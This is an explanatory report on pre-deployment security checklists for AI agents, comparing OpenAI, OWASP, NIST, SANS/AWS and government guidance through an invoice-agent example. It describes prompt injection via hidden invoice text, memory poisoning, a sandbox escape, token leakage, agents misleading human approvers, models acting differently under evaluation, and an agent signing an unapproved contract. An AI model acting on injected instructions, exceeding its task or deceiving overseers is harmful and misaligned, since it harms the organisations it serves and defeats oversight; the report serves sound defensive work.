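# Pre-deployment security checklists for AI agents: what they cover and whether they reduce incidents

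## AI agents, security checklists, and what must hold for a checklist to prevent incidents

A pre-deployment security checklist is a list of security requirements that an organisation works through before giving an AI agent access to its real systems. Governments, standards bodies, AI companies and security vendors publish such lists, or material for them. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) ends with seven items for deciding which agents are "ready for production". The lists are meant to reduce incidents at organisations that comply. Whether they do depends on what they contain, how well the measures work, what happens to those measures after launch, and how honestly people answer.

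### An agent that processes invoices

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, chooses which tools to call and acts on the results. A tool is any function the model can call, such as a mailbox search or a payment. Software called the harness connects the model to its instructions, its tools and the environment where its actions run. In an agent that processes a company's invoices, for example, the harness passes the model a new invoice, and the model requests a lookup of the matching purchase order. The harness runs the lookup and returns the result. The model then compares the two documents and requests a payment. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes this as a loop of planning, selecting a tool, executing it and updating the state. The loop ends when the agent reaches the goal, exhausts its budget or refuses.

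The agent also needs credentials, which are the passwords, keys or temporary tokens that the mail server and the payment system use to identify it. The payment system will accept a request that carries a valid credential even if nobody wanted the request made.

OpenAI illustrates the gap with an invoice agent much like this one. The agent finds that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and it tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor may be approved and the amount may be within the limit, but a renewal is a contract, and nobody gave the agent the job of signing contracts. In OpenAI's comparison, an employee would recognise a new commitment and escalate it, and conventional software would stop because the payment falls outside its rules. The agent may infer that renewing supports its task, and pay. Employees also sign things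 they shouldn't, but the problem remains that every technical check can pass while the company takes on an obligation that no one approved.

Unlike the renewal, a prompt injection involves an attacker, who hides instructions in content that the agent reads. The agent then follows them as if they came from its user. For example, an invoice could include an instruction, in white text on a white background, to send all future payments to a new account. This can work because the model receives both the user's instructions and the invoice as text and cannot reliably tell them apart. Dehghantanha calls this the indirect form, as opposed to a user typing the malicious instruction directly, and advises operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction it receives.

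Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. The invoice agent could read purchase orders and pay known vendors, but not add vendors or change bank details, and its credential would expire when the batch is finished. These limits would weaken the attack with the new account number. They would help much less with the subscription, because the agent must be able to pay known vendors to do its ordinary work. OpenAI therefore also recommends an independent approval step before any new commitment.

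A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what running code can reach, including files and network addresses. If hidden text leads the agent to run a script that sends vendor records to an unknown server, a sandbox can block the connection. OpenAI points out that a harness does not provide this isolation by itself; someone has to build it into the environment around the agent. A sandbox still allows access to whatever the task requires, which for this agent includes the payment system.

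An incident is an event in which an agent's action caused harm or served an attacker. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam et al., 2026) uses nearly the same definition. Its cases include agents that did harm while simply doing their task, and it also counts demonstrations on shipped products. A demonstration is good evidence of a weakness, but it has no victim and so no loss that a checklist could have prevented. Demonstrations and incidents therefore need separate counts.

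### What counts as a checklist

A pre-deployment checklist is a list of security requirements that someone must confirm before an agent goes live or gains new access. Each requirement is either met or unmet, and an unmet requirement is a reason not to deploy the agent or grant the access. The completed checklist records that person's answers, which can be wrong. The definition includes new access because it changes the risk. For example, a company may clear an agent to read invoices in March and want it to pay them in June.

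*National Checklist Program for IT Products* (Quinn and Heiserman, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a checklist more narrowly, as instructions or machine-executable files that configure one product to a chosen level of risk, verify the settings or detect unauthorised changes to them. A script can check most of what such a checklist covers, but not whether an agent has an accountable owner, which is part of the first item on OpenAI's list. In medicine, *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams*, a study protocol, describes two ways of using a checklist. In Read-Do, people follow it while they perform the task, and in Do-Confirm, they go through it afterwards to verify that nothing is missing. A launch form is mostly Do-Confirm, because engineers complete it after they have built the agent, when they want to release it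 and need the form to do so.

Several other documents get mixed up with checklists. The entries for the invoice agent are made up for illustration.

| Document | What it holds | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked list of risks | What can go wrong, most serious first | "An attacker may redirect the agent" |
| Catalogue of safeguards | Measures to choose from, for many kinds of system | Every known way to restrict a payment |
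| Checklist | Requirements that someone confirms before launch | "The agent cannot change bank details: yes or no" |
| Certification | An outside body's finding that a product or organisation meets a standard | A certificate held by the company that hosts the agent |
| Capability evaluation | A measurement of what a model or agent can do | How often the agent gets round a payment limit when told to try |
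| Safety case | A structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use | Reasons to believe that large wrong payments will stay rare |

One document often supplies material for another. Quinn and Heiserman encourage developers to keep a "catalog of controls" ("control" is the standards' word for the technical or organisational safeguard behind an item) and to generate checklists from it for particular environments. The Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom recommend capability evaluations throughout an agent's development, and separately list prerequisites to consider before introducing agents. A company could turn the evaluation into a checklist item, "we have evaluated the agent", but a "yes" would not show how well the agent performed.

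The writer of a safety case has to argue that the safeguards are enough. A checklist relies on its writer's belief that an agent meeting every item is safe enough to launch, but the person completing it never has to defend that belief. This difference matters most when judging whether checklists prevent incidents.

### A top ten of risks as a launch gate

The definition is harder to apply when a company makes a document titled "Top 10 risks" a condition of launch. The usual candidate comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation best known for its Top 10 of web application risks. In December 2025 it published a separate Top 10 for agentic applications, which it describes as a "clear starting point" for reducing risk (OWASP, 2025). The entries are risks, such as "Agent Goal Hijack". But Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), who helped lead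 the work, also advertise "actionable mitigations" in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, so the document contains safeguards too. If the company's launch form has ten lines, one per risk, each reading "addressed: yes or no", it is unclear whether the form counts as a checklist.

The agentic Top 10 is a list of risks. A company that has someone confirm all ten items before launch is using it as a checklist in form, but a risk such as "goal hijack" is not a requirement that an agent can meet. "We have addressed goal hijack" is a requirement, but a team can satisfy it by holding a meeting, and two conscientious reviewers could give opposite answers about the same agent. The company has a checklist in the full sense if it instead works through the mitigations and writes items such as "a person outside the project approves every change to a vendor's bank details". Palo Alto Networks' *The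 Agentic AI Survival Guide* is a commercial attempt at this conversion, offering a "practical defense checklist" based on the agentic Top 10.

OWASP has had this problem before with its Top 10 list for web applications. Organisations have treated that list as a de facto standard since 2003, although OWASP calls it primarily an awareness document and "the bare minimum" for anyone who uses it as a coding or testing standard. OWASP says the list is hard to use as a standard because it documents risks and "not necessarily easily testable issues". Insecure Design, an entry in the 2021 edition, is beyond the scope of most forms of testing. The problem seems to have grown. In *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026), the security firm NVISO notes that the categories have become broader, that half of them now cover more than 30 types of weakness each, and that OWASP no longer claims the list is testable. OWASP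 recommends a different document, the Application Security Verification Standard, for verification. But OWASP is partly responsible for the confusion, because the project's main page also tells companies to adopt the Top 10.

### The four conditions

Quinn and Heiserman, who oversee security checklists, write that a good checklist will typically reduce the number of ways to attack a system, but that no checklist can make a system completely secure. Reducing the number of ways to attack a system does not necessarily reduce incidents. For compliance to reduce incidents, four further conditions must hold.

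A checklist's items must address the causes of the incidents that would otherwise happen. Coverage is the share of those incidents whose cause at least one item addresses. A checklist that deals thoroughly with hidden instructions and stolen credentials can still miss the subscription renewal, because that incident involved no attack.

The safeguard must also stop the harm when it is in place and working as intended. A filter for hidden instructions may catch one written in white text but miss the same instruction worded as an ordinary payment notice. Attackers can also adjust to the particular defence they face, which researchers call an adaptive attack. Dehghantanha argues that no single safeguard is reliable under worst-case inputs. If so, any one checklist item would be only partly effective, even when implemented well.

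The safeguard also has to keep working after deployment. The six agencies describe a hypothetical procurement agent whose owners give it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and review its permissions only at first deployment. Over time, other agents come to trust its outputs. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in its workflow, inherits all that access, and can alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because every action carries the trusted agent's identity. This is possible partly because the first review allowed too much access and partly because nobody reviewed the permissions again. Quinn and Heiserman have the same concern about ordinary software, where settings drift and checklists go out of date as products change. They want automated tools to keep verifying the configuration after launch.

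Finally, the answers have to be true. Most checklists rest on attestation, an organisation's own statement that a safeguard is in place, and some statements are hard to check even when the organisation cooperates. OWASP gives the example of security logging, where a scanning tool can detect that logging is absent, but a reviewer has to interview people and ask for samples of past responses to learn whether the logging works and whether anyone responds to it. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their systems, may be able to trigger a response only in a test environment, which companies rarely monitor the way they monitor the live one.

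With each condition written as a share, the number of prevented incidents is a simple product:

prevented = expected incidents × coverage × effect × durability × truth

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group of organisations would have 100 incidents without any of the safeguards on a checklist. The checklist items address the causes of 80% of those incidents. The safeguards stop 90% of the incidents they address, 80% of the safeguards are still in place when needed, and 70% of the "yes" answers were true at launch. The checklist then prevents about 40 incidents (100 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7), and 60 still happen even though each share is at least 70%. The share of incidents prevented can't exceed the smallest of the four shares, so if the items addressed the causes of only 30% of incidents, the checklist would prevent at most 30. The example also gives a rough idea of which improvements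 would help most. Making every safeguard perfectly effective would raise the number of incidents prevented from 40 to 45, while making every answer true would raise it to 58.

The multiplication assumes that the shares are independent, and they may well not be. Suppose half of the 80 covered incidents would fall on careful organisations, whose answers are all true and whose safeguards all last, and half on careless ones, where 40% of answers are true and 60% of safeguards last. The averages are still 0.7 and 0.8, but the total is now about 45. If instead the settings that are easiest to confirm truthfully are also the easiest to switch off later, the total can fall to 36 with the same averages.

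A second assumption is that blocked attackers do not find another way in. If 20 of the 40 prevented incidents were attacks, and half of those attackers then got in by a route that no checklist item covers, the net reduction would be 30 incidents. Blocked mistakes are probably less likely than blocked attacks to happen by another route, although an agent that cannot renew a subscription with one tool may try another.

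The formula also attributes the safeguards' entire effect to the checklist. If a company would have built the sandbox anyway, the checklist's requirement for one adds nothing, so the checklist's contribution could be well below 40.

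## What the checklists require, item by item

The main documents differ greatly in length and form. None of them is law, so a company can ignore them or follow only the items it likes unless a customer, an insurer or a regulator requires them.

### The documents

The longest checklist is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies published in 2026 for government, critical infrastructure and industry. It describes 15 risks in five categories and recommends 108 practices under 22 headings. It also makes 14 recommendations about future threats and lists 18 general cyber security prerequisites in an appendix, for a total of 140 items. Of the 108 practices, 48 cover designing and developing agents and are mainly for the companies that make them. One of these is to train the model in a simulated environment, which a company that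 buys its invoice agent can't do, though it can ask whether the seller did. The other 60 cover deploying and operating agents, so they also apply to the buyer.

More than 100 people contributed to OWASP's agentic Top 10, and its review board included representatives of NIST and the European Commission. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a slide deck by one of the project's leaders, covers the ten risks and includes a page of things to do and avoid. Attackers can redirect an agent's goals, misuse its tools, abuse its identity, or plant something in its supply chain, code, memory or messages to other agents. The other three risks are failures that cascade from one agent to the next, people trusting an agent too much, and agents that go rogue.

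LatticeFlow's *OWASP / Agentic Top 10*, another vendor's checklist based on the ten risks, lists 41 safeguards. Some have automated pass-or-fail checks for agents on one platform, Claude Managed Agents. Of the 36 safeguards for the first nine risks, 18 have no check, including all four for messages between agents.

OpenAI published its guide in August 2026 for chief information security officers, the executives responsible for a company's security. The seven-item checklist at the end leaves out many of the guide's recommendations, including some of the requirements below.

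Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, wrote a chapter with three AWS specialists for companies that run or are building agents. The chapter is part of a 2026 eBook that the SANS Institute produced with experts from the large cloud companies. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* describes the chapter in some detail. Rittenhouse also summarises it in AWS's *Agentic security*, which promotes three AWS security products as well.

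Singapore has two sets of guidance. The Cyber Security Agency's *Securing Agentic AI*, dated 17 June 2026, is an addendum to the agency's earlier guidelines on AI security and addresses "system owners". Its measures are voluntary, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore CSA's addendum on securing agentic AI systems* (2026). The Infocomm Media Development Authority launched a governance framework for agents in January 2026, which is also non-binding, according to Inside Privacy's *Singapore issues governance and security guidance for agentic AI*.

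The table compares the other documents on twelve requirements. The OWASP column is based on Sotiropoulos's slides and the last column on two summaries of the chapter, so a dash there may mark a requirement that is in the full text but was left out of a short summary.

| Item | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | OWASP, per Sotiropoulos | OpenAI | SANS and AWS, per Help Net Security and AWS |
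|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory and owner | Registry that controls access; risk ownership in policy | List of software components | Inventory with owner, purpose and reach | – |
| Threat model | Yes, from current catalogues of threats | Supplies ten risks | Failure and abuse scenarios | – |
| Identity and credentials | Own keys; credentials expire with the job | Tokens tied to a workflow | Own identity; short-lived credentials | Own identity; temporary credentials |
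| Least privilege | Exact resources, operations and times | Strict limits on tools | Limits set by the task | User's permissions as ceiling; refusal by default |
| Sandbox and outbound traffic | Isolation; approval for outbound connections | Sandboxing | Limits on files, network and processes | Outbound traffic cut off in an incident |
| Tools and add-ons | Approved tools and versions | Signed, fixed versions | Registry; review of new functions | – |
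| Untrusted content | Filters and validation | Filters; checks on memory | Cannot authorise serious actions | Kept apart from sensitive data and outside communication |
| Human approval | High-impact actions | Approval per action | "Independent check" | High-impact actions, whatever the model's confidence |
| Adversarial testing | Before and after launch | Regular | Realistic attacks and bad tool calls | – |
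| Logging | Includes internal reasoning | Everything | Decisions and effects; little content | Every prompt, tool call and response |
| Stop, revoke, restore | Tested response plans; rollback | Throttles and segmentation | Separate powers to stop and revoke; drills | Four kinds of containment; protected backups |
| Review after changes | Continuous evaluation and audits | Continuing assurance | When tools, data, autonomy or environment change | Continuous monitoring |

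### Inventory and owner

A company must know which agents it has and who is responsible for each one. OpenAI wants an inventory of pilot and production agents that records each agent's owner, business purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take. The six agencies want a registry that staff periodically compare with the agents running, and they would deny access to any agent missing from it. If an accountant set up an agent on her own laptop, she probably wouldn't add it to an inventory, but a registry that controls access would block it from the payment system.

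A reviewer can test the inventory by listing every identity that requested a payment last month and checking that each one appears there. The invoice agent's entry might name the finance manager as its owner and "pay approved invoices" as its purpose. The owner could then see that renewing a subscription falls outside that purpose.

### Threat model

A threat model is a written account of how an agent could cause harm and what would stop it. OpenAI recommends tracing the path from untrusted content to an action with serious consequences, then identifying the independent limit on that action. It also suggests working out the "maximum completed effect", the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision is required. If the settings limit the invoice agent to $5,000 per payment, but it can make 200 payments overnight before anyone checks, its maximum completed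 effect is $1 million.

A reviewer should be able to find, for any scenario in the document, the limit that applies, the person responsible for it, and the changes that would require another review. The agencies advise starting from public catalogues, including MITRE ATLAS, which collects attacks on AI systems, but warn that ATLAS and OWASP's older list for language models may miss attacks unique to agents. The team also has to add ordinary mistakes, such as the subscription renewal, because a catalogue of attacks won't contain them.

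### Separate identity and short-lived credentials

The agent needs an identity that no employee or other agent shares, and its credentials should expire soon after the work is done. Sotiropoulos describes what can go wrong otherwise. A coding assistant holds a powerful token for GitHub, a service that stores software, and the token leaks to a less privileged agent when one hands a task to the other. An attacker then sends the second agent a crafted request that makes it use the token to delete or publish a private repository.

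OpenAI proposes a chain of credentials. Each task starts with a token tied to the agent and the person who requested the work. The agent's software exchanges this token for narrower, short-lived credentials, each for one system and one kind of action. The company keeps longer-lived secrets out of the text the model processes, because a hidden instruction there could extract them. The agencies ask for much more, including a fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call and proof that the agent is running unmodified code. Few buyers of an invoice agent could check whether it meets these requirements.

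A tester can easily check the basic requirement by finishing a batch of invoices and then trying to make a payment with that batch's credential, which the payment system should refuse. The payment records should also show the agent's own identity and, separately, the accountant who started the batch.

### Least privilege

All the documents call for least privilege, but they base the limit on different things. Rittenhouse and Johnson, as Help Net Security reports, base it on the user's permissions, so an agent should not be able to retrieve a record that the person it acts for cannot retrieve through the normal application. They want the company's existing permission system to filter the records before any reach the model. This works well for an agent that answers employees' questions, but it offers less protection with an invoice agent that acts for a finance director, who may be allowed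 to add vendors and change bank details. OpenAI bases the limit on the task, so the invoice agent could do neither, whoever started it.

The chapter also recommends refusing every tool call unless a rule allows it, which Rittenhouse and Johnson call the most critical pattern for securing agents. Separate software judges each call by what it touches and what would happen if it went wrong. Because this software doesn't depend on the model's judgement, it keeps working when a hidden instruction has taken over the agent. The agencies likewise want a decision on each request, because an attacker can exploit an old permission that the system checked only at start-up.

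A tester can check the limits on an agent's payment access by using the agent's own credential to try to add a vendor, change an account number and pay an unknown company. If the payment system blocks these attempts, that is better evidence than a screenshot of the settings or a refusal from the agent, which might answer differently next time.

### Sandbox and limits on outbound traffic

OpenAI argues that permission to analyse customer records is incomplete without limits on where the data can go. A sandbox can set those limits. The agencies recommend separating high-risk agents from other systems and denying agents write access to their logs. They also say a person should approve actions such as outbound connections. LatticeFlow has a stricter, more testable rule that the network allows connections only to destinations on an approved list.

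For the invoice agent, the list might contain the mail server, the purchasing database, the payment system and the model provider. A tester inside the sandbox would try to contact an address that isn't on the list and to open a file the task doesn't need. The tester should also try the permitted routes, because an agent allowed to email vendors could send them confidential records.

Having a sandbox is weak evidence that an agent is isolated. Sotiropoulos describes a demonstration attack on Auto-GPT, an early open-source agent, which was running inside a software container. An attacker's web page led the agent to download and run a script, which exploited mistakes in the container's configuration to reach the host computer.

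### Vetting of tools and add-ons

Agents often use tools made by other companies, and those tools can change after they have been approved. OpenAI gives the example of a read-only connector that gains write access after an update. It recommends blocking each new function until the connector's owner has reviewed it. The company deploying the agent should also review tools in combination, since a tool that reads sensitive data and a tool that sends messages are each harmless alone, but an agent with both could send that data out.

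The agencies want a registry of third-party components and an approved list of tools and versions that staff regularly verify. They also want components kept up to date, which can conflict with using only versions that have been checked. A company that can't review updates quickly has to choose between keeping an old weakness and installing an unchecked update. The agencies' most unusual recommendation is that tool descriptions follow a standard format without persuasive language, because agents choose tools partly by reading the descriptions and more often pick tools with persuasive ones.

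Suppose an update adds a "create vendor" function to the invoice agent's currency-conversion add-on. The evidence would be a list of installed tools and versions that matches the approved list, and a failed attempt to call the new function.

### Untrusted content

The safeguards vary most for prompt injection. The agencies recommend filtering out malicious instructions and validating everything the agent receives, but expect these measures only to "partially mitigate" the common risks. OpenAI puts less weight on recognising malicious instructions and requires that untrusted content cannot by itself authorise a sensitive action. For example, an agent may read hidden text in an invoice and try to follow its instruction to pay a new account, but the payment system still rejects the new account number.

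According to Help Net Security, Rittenhouse and Johnson add a design rule that no single agent should combine access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The invoice agent has all three, since it looks up vendor records, reads strangers' documents, and sends payments and emails. The company could split it into one component that reads the invoice and extracts only the vendor number, order number and amount, and another that receives those fields and requests the payment. A dishonest vendor could still inflate the amount, but the fields would contain no free text in which to hide an instruction.

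An agent that keeps notes between tasks can act on false information long after reading it. Sotiropoulos describes an attack on Google's Gemini in which crafted text entered the assistant's long-term memory and affected its answers weeks later. Similarly, the invoice agent might read a forged email in March, record that a vendor has changed banks, and rely on that note in June. Sotiropoulos therefore recommends validating content before the agent stores it.

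A check on this item can be very weak. One LatticeFlow check is whether the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, includes an instruction to treat inputs as untrusted. Rittenhouse and Johnson warn that such prompts can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden", and OpenAI calls instructions alone a weak defence. LatticeFlow pairs this check with a simulated attack over several turns, which is much better evidence. LatticeFlow also checks for validation of tool outputs, but it says this check always fails on the Claude platform, which doesn't support that safeguard. A company that required a pass on every check could never launch an agent there.

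### Human approval of consequential actions

The agencies want a person to approve any high-impact action before the agent takes it. System designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions are high-impact, based on their likely impact and how easily someone could reverse them. Rittenhouse and Johnson also send high-impact actions to a person regardless of how confident the model appears, and let low-impact actions run unattended when confidence is high.

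OpenAI's checklist requires an "independent check" before an agent sends funds, changes records or contacts customers. Read literally, this applies to every payment the invoice agent makes. But in OpenAI's example, routine invoices proceed and only a new commitment needs escalation, so the check on an ordinary payment could presumably be an automatic rule, such as a match with a purchase order. The item doesn't specify whether a person has to be involved, so two companies could answer "yes" with very different arrangements.

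The documents also differ on whether another AI system can do the checking. The agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. Rittenhouse and Johnson say that "the model is never the control", and OpenAI accepts AI reviewers as advisers but not as the only protection against an action that must never happen automatically. The stricter position seems safer for payments, because several agents that use the same model and read the same doctored invoice may well make the same mistake, and a fixed rule on bank details has little downside.

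An agent can mislead the person approving its actions, which OWASP counts among its ten risks. In Sotiropoulos's example, an attacker has altered an assistant's memory. The assistant tells a finance employee that a supplier payment is safe because it has verified the policy requirements, and the employee approves the fraudulent payment. Human approval therefore depends partly on what the approver sees. OpenAI wants the request to show the proposed effect, the affected system and the destination. LatticeFlow asks for a plain-language risk summary that the model did not write. For a changed bank account, the screen should show the old number beside the new one, and a test payment should stay on hold until someone has compared them.

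### Adversarial testing

Before launch, testers should attack the agent and confirm that its safeguards hold. OpenAI says the tests should cover malicious instructions in retrieved content and inappropriate tool calls, and should confirm that responders can stop the agent. It also distinguishes what the agent attempted from what it completed. For example, if an invoice agent tries to pay a fraudster and the payment limit blocks it, the agent has behaved badly but the safeguard has worked.

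The agencies are more demanding about method. Because an agent can respond differently to the same input, they recommend repeated attempts to draw out its full range of behaviour. They also want testers to vary the agent's tools, model and degree of autonomy, as well as the timing of the test, partly because some models behave differently during evaluations. A useful report would therefore cover several wordings of each hidden instruction and give the number of attempts and how many succeeded. A single test in which the agent ignored white text hidden in an invoice would show very little.

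Yet the agencies that recommend this test also write that gaps in current evaluation methods make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible". The recommendation is still reasonable because the test can reveal problems, even if passing it proves little.

### Logging

Someone must be able to reconstruct later who authorised an action, what the agent did and what changed. A reviewer could check this by picking one of last month's payments at random and asking a person outside the team to trace it from the bank back to the invoice, the purchase order and the accountant who started the batch.

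The checklists differ on how much to record. Rittenhouse and Johnson want every prompt, tool call and response kept in storage that nobody can alter, according to Help Net Security. The agencies want monitoring to include user prompts, memory and the agent's internal reasoning. OpenAI wants sensitive content minimised or redacted, and argues that useful evidence "does not require indiscriminate collection of content". Its minimum is a record of the people, decisions, actions and effects, with references to the relevant material.

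If the company using the invoice agent discards the text of invoices, investigators may never find the hidden instruction that redirected a payment. If it keeps everything in unalterable storage, it accumulates bank details and personal data that it cannot easily delete. The agencies also acknowledge that complete logs are so large and repetitive that the useful parts are hard to find. The company could keep the original invoice in the accounting system and put a reference to it in the log. This would follow OpenAI's guidance and preserve most of what an investigator needs, though not the agent's reasoning.

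### Stop, revoke and restore

OpenAI distinguishes stopping an agent from revoking its access. Ending a task may leave a valid token with another service, and revoking a credential may not halt work already under way. Responders need to be able to do both, and they also need a recovery plan. Backups help less with recovery here than they do with ordinary software. The agencies recommend a way to return an agent to an earlier version, and Rittenhouse and Johnson want backups that the agent's credentials cannot reach. Both would help after an agent deleted vendor records, but neither can reverse a payment, so the invoice agent's plan needs a contact at the bank and a procedure for recalling transfers.

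The documents differ on how much to shut down. OpenAI recommends revoking the narrowest affected authority so that useful work can continue. The chapter, as Help Net Security describes it, has the system revoke credentials, block outbound traffic, disable tools and restrict data all at once. Its automatic cut-offs suspend the agent without waiting for a person. OpenAI also allows automatic containment, but only for bounded actions that the company has approved in advance. A narrow response may miss the attacker's second route. A broad one can leave a payment batch half finished, but that is usually the smaller problem for an agent that sends money.

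The company can find out whether any of this works only by running a drill. It could plant a fraudulent invoice in a test environment and measure the time from the alarm to the last payment. Rittenhouse and Johnson propose a related measure, "attack surface minutes", which is how long a weakness stays exploitable before a person or system contains it. Help Net Security points out that agents act in milliseconds, so even a few minutes leaves time for many payments.

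### Review after changes

OpenAI requires a new review when an agent gains tools, data access, autonomy or an execution environment that could change its impact. The list doesn't mention a change of model. If the vendor replaces the invoice agent's model but not its tools, a company could comply without reviewing anything, even though the new model may respond differently to a hidden instruction. The agencies do recommend that evaluations vary the model, among other conditions. They also recommend continuous evaluation, which should catch unannounced changes.

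Monitoring after launch takes time to become useful. Rittenhouse and Johnson advise collecting at least 30 days of normal behaviour from the highest-risk agents before adjusting the rules that detect anomalies. Help Net Security notes that those agents are running during that month. A company could reduce the risk by having the invoice agent only prepare payments for the first month, with a person sending them.

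Evidence for this item would be a dated review of each change in the agent's history, including those the vendor made. An agent that has changed eleven times does not meet the item if the only review on file is from launch.

### Low-risk tasks only, or gradual expansion

In their introduction, the agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Paying invoices is arguably neither, so this advice rules out the invoice agent before the checklist items apply, and the company should leave payments to a person or conventional software. OpenAI instead offers an "expansion gate", which requires a company to document how an agent could fail or be abused, what can influence its decisions, and which actions need approval before increasing its reach. An agent that only reads invoices could pass this gate and start paying them.

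The agencies do not apply their own rule consistently. They also recommend phased deployment with "progressively increasing access and autonomy", and they describe approval procedures for high-stakes actions, which an agent confined to low-risk tasks would never take. By the conclusion, they describe low-risk tasks as a starting point. Perhaps they mean the introduction as a limit for now and the stricter practices for organisations that go beyond it. They also recommend mechanisms that prevent an agent approved for low-risk work from moving into riskier work on its own, which fits that reading. But they set no threshold for when an organisation may deliberately move an agent into riskier work.

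OpenAI sets no threshold either. Teams can consider expanding an agent's capabilities as they gain evidence that its limits work, and each team decides how much evidence is enough. OpenAI also sells agents, so it benefits when companies give them more to do. The agencies are responsible for security and lose little when a company automates less.

The agencies raise an option missing from OpenAI's seven items, which is to simplify or abolish a repetitive task instead of giving it to an agent. OpenAI's comparison gives this idea some support, since conventional software can also pay approved invoices, without the risk of an unwanted renewal. If nearly all of a company's invoices match a purchase order, conventional software could pay those, and the agent could prepare the exceptions for a person to decide.

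## What comes from ordinary software security and what does not

Most of the twelve requirements are older than AI agents. The inventory and the sandbox carry over unchanged, since a company can record an agent's owner as it would a server's and isolate the agent as it would any untrusted code. Nine others carry over with changes. Only the requirement on untrusted content lacks a real forerunner, because the standard fix for the closest older problem does not work on a language model.

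| Requirement | Older practice | What changes for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory and owner | Asset inventories | Nothing |
| Sandbox and outbound traffic | Isolation of untrusted code; firewalls | Nothing |
| Threat model | STRIDE and similar methods | Harm can happen without an attacker |
| Identity and credentials | Accounts for programs | Records must show both the agent and the person it acts for |
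| Least privilege | The same principle, since 1975 | The access a task needs is harder to list in advance |
| Tools and add-ons | Software bills of materials | A tool's description can influence the agent |
| Human approval | A second signature | The agent may write the request that the approver reads |
| Adversarial testing | Penetration testing | The same attack can fail once and then succeed |
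| Logging | Audit logs | A list of actions doesn't show why the agent chose them |
| Stop, revoke, restore | Incident response plans | The agent may be the source of the incident |
| Review after changes | Change control | A new model can behave differently with the same tools |
| Untrusted content | Input validation; parameterised queries | The model has no separate channel for instructions |

### Where the older requirements come from

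Saltzer and Schroeder gave the classic statement of least privilege in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), applying the principle to every program and every user. They also recommended mechanisms that need two keys to unlock, which is the idea behind having a second person approve a payment.

Least privilege suits conventional programs because developers know in advance which files and systems their programs will use. An agent chooses its steps as it works, so the access it needs is harder to list beforehand. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that NIST staff asked in a February 2026 concept paper whether an agent's permissions should adapt in real time. Adaptive permissions seem risky if an agent can gain access by saying it needs it, because a hidden instruction could influence what the agent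 says. The invoice agent doesn't need them, since its task is narrow enough for its access to be listed in advance.

The best-known method of threat modelling is STRIDE, which Microsoft engineers devised in 1999. The letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. A team checks whether any of the six could happen in each part of a system. A forged email about a vendor's new bank account is spoofing, for example. The unwanted subscription renewal fits none of the six, since the agent used only privileges it had.

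Zero trust, which NIST described in its Special Publication (SP) 800-207 in 2020, means that a system doesn't trust a request merely because it comes from inside the company's network. Checking every tool call against a rule applies this idea. Agents often run on shared or borrowed credentials, so it can be hard to tell who is making a request. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026) summarises ten principles for agent identity that three NIST staff and a colleague at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, published in October 2026. The principles largely match what the checklists ask for on identity, access, approval and logging. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten, so a company that used them as a launch checklist might be unable to meet every item.

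A software bill of materials lists the components in a piece of software, so a company can quickly check whether it runs one with a newly discovered flaw. This works for an agent's add-ons too, but the list would not reveal that an add-on's description contains text that sways the model.

NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (SP 800-218) is for people who make software. A supplement for generative AI, SP 800-218A, identifies the security-critical parts of a model and good practices for protecting them, according to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*. In December 2025, NIST released a draft revision of the main framework.

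NIST's collection of configuration checklists, started in 2003, is the oldest of these programmes to use the word "checklist". The government technology news site MeriTalk reported that the draft of NIST's latest checklist guidelines extended their scope to AI systems, and Quinn and Heiserman published the final version in May 2026. Such a checklist could cover an agent's sandbox and network settings, but not the model's behaviour.

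### How NIST tailors its catalogue to AI

SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of roughly a thousand security and privacy safeguards. A companion document selects three security baselines from it, for systems where a breach would have a low, moderate or high impact. An overlay adapts a baseline to a particular technology or setting. It can add, modify or remove safeguards and fill in values the catalogue leaves open, according to NIST's *Security and Privacy Control Overlay Overview*. The result may be stricter or less strict than the baseline. NIST has previously written overlays for industrial control systems and email.

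In August 2025 NIST proposed a set of overlays for AI, a project it called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025), in *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays*, presented a method with four steps. Applied to the invoice agent, they would look something like this:

1. Define the use case. A single agent reads invoices from outside vendors, checks them against purchase orders and requests payments.
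2. Assess the risks, including the threat, the weakness, the likelihood and the impact. One risk is that hidden text in an invoice redirects a payment.
3. Choose safeguards from the catalogue and tailor them. Least privilege is entry AC-06, and its existing text already covers programs that act for a user. The overlay could add an explanation that the agent should be unable to change bank details, even when the person who started the batch can.
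4. Compare the result with what the company already has. It may find that its access rules restrict employees but not the account under which the agent runs.

Tailoring can also mean applying a safeguard to only some parts of the system, or replacing it with another that does the same job. Pillitteri and Vassilev give the example of model poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model. They list eleven entries already in the catalogue that might help, including malicious code protection and supply chain controls.

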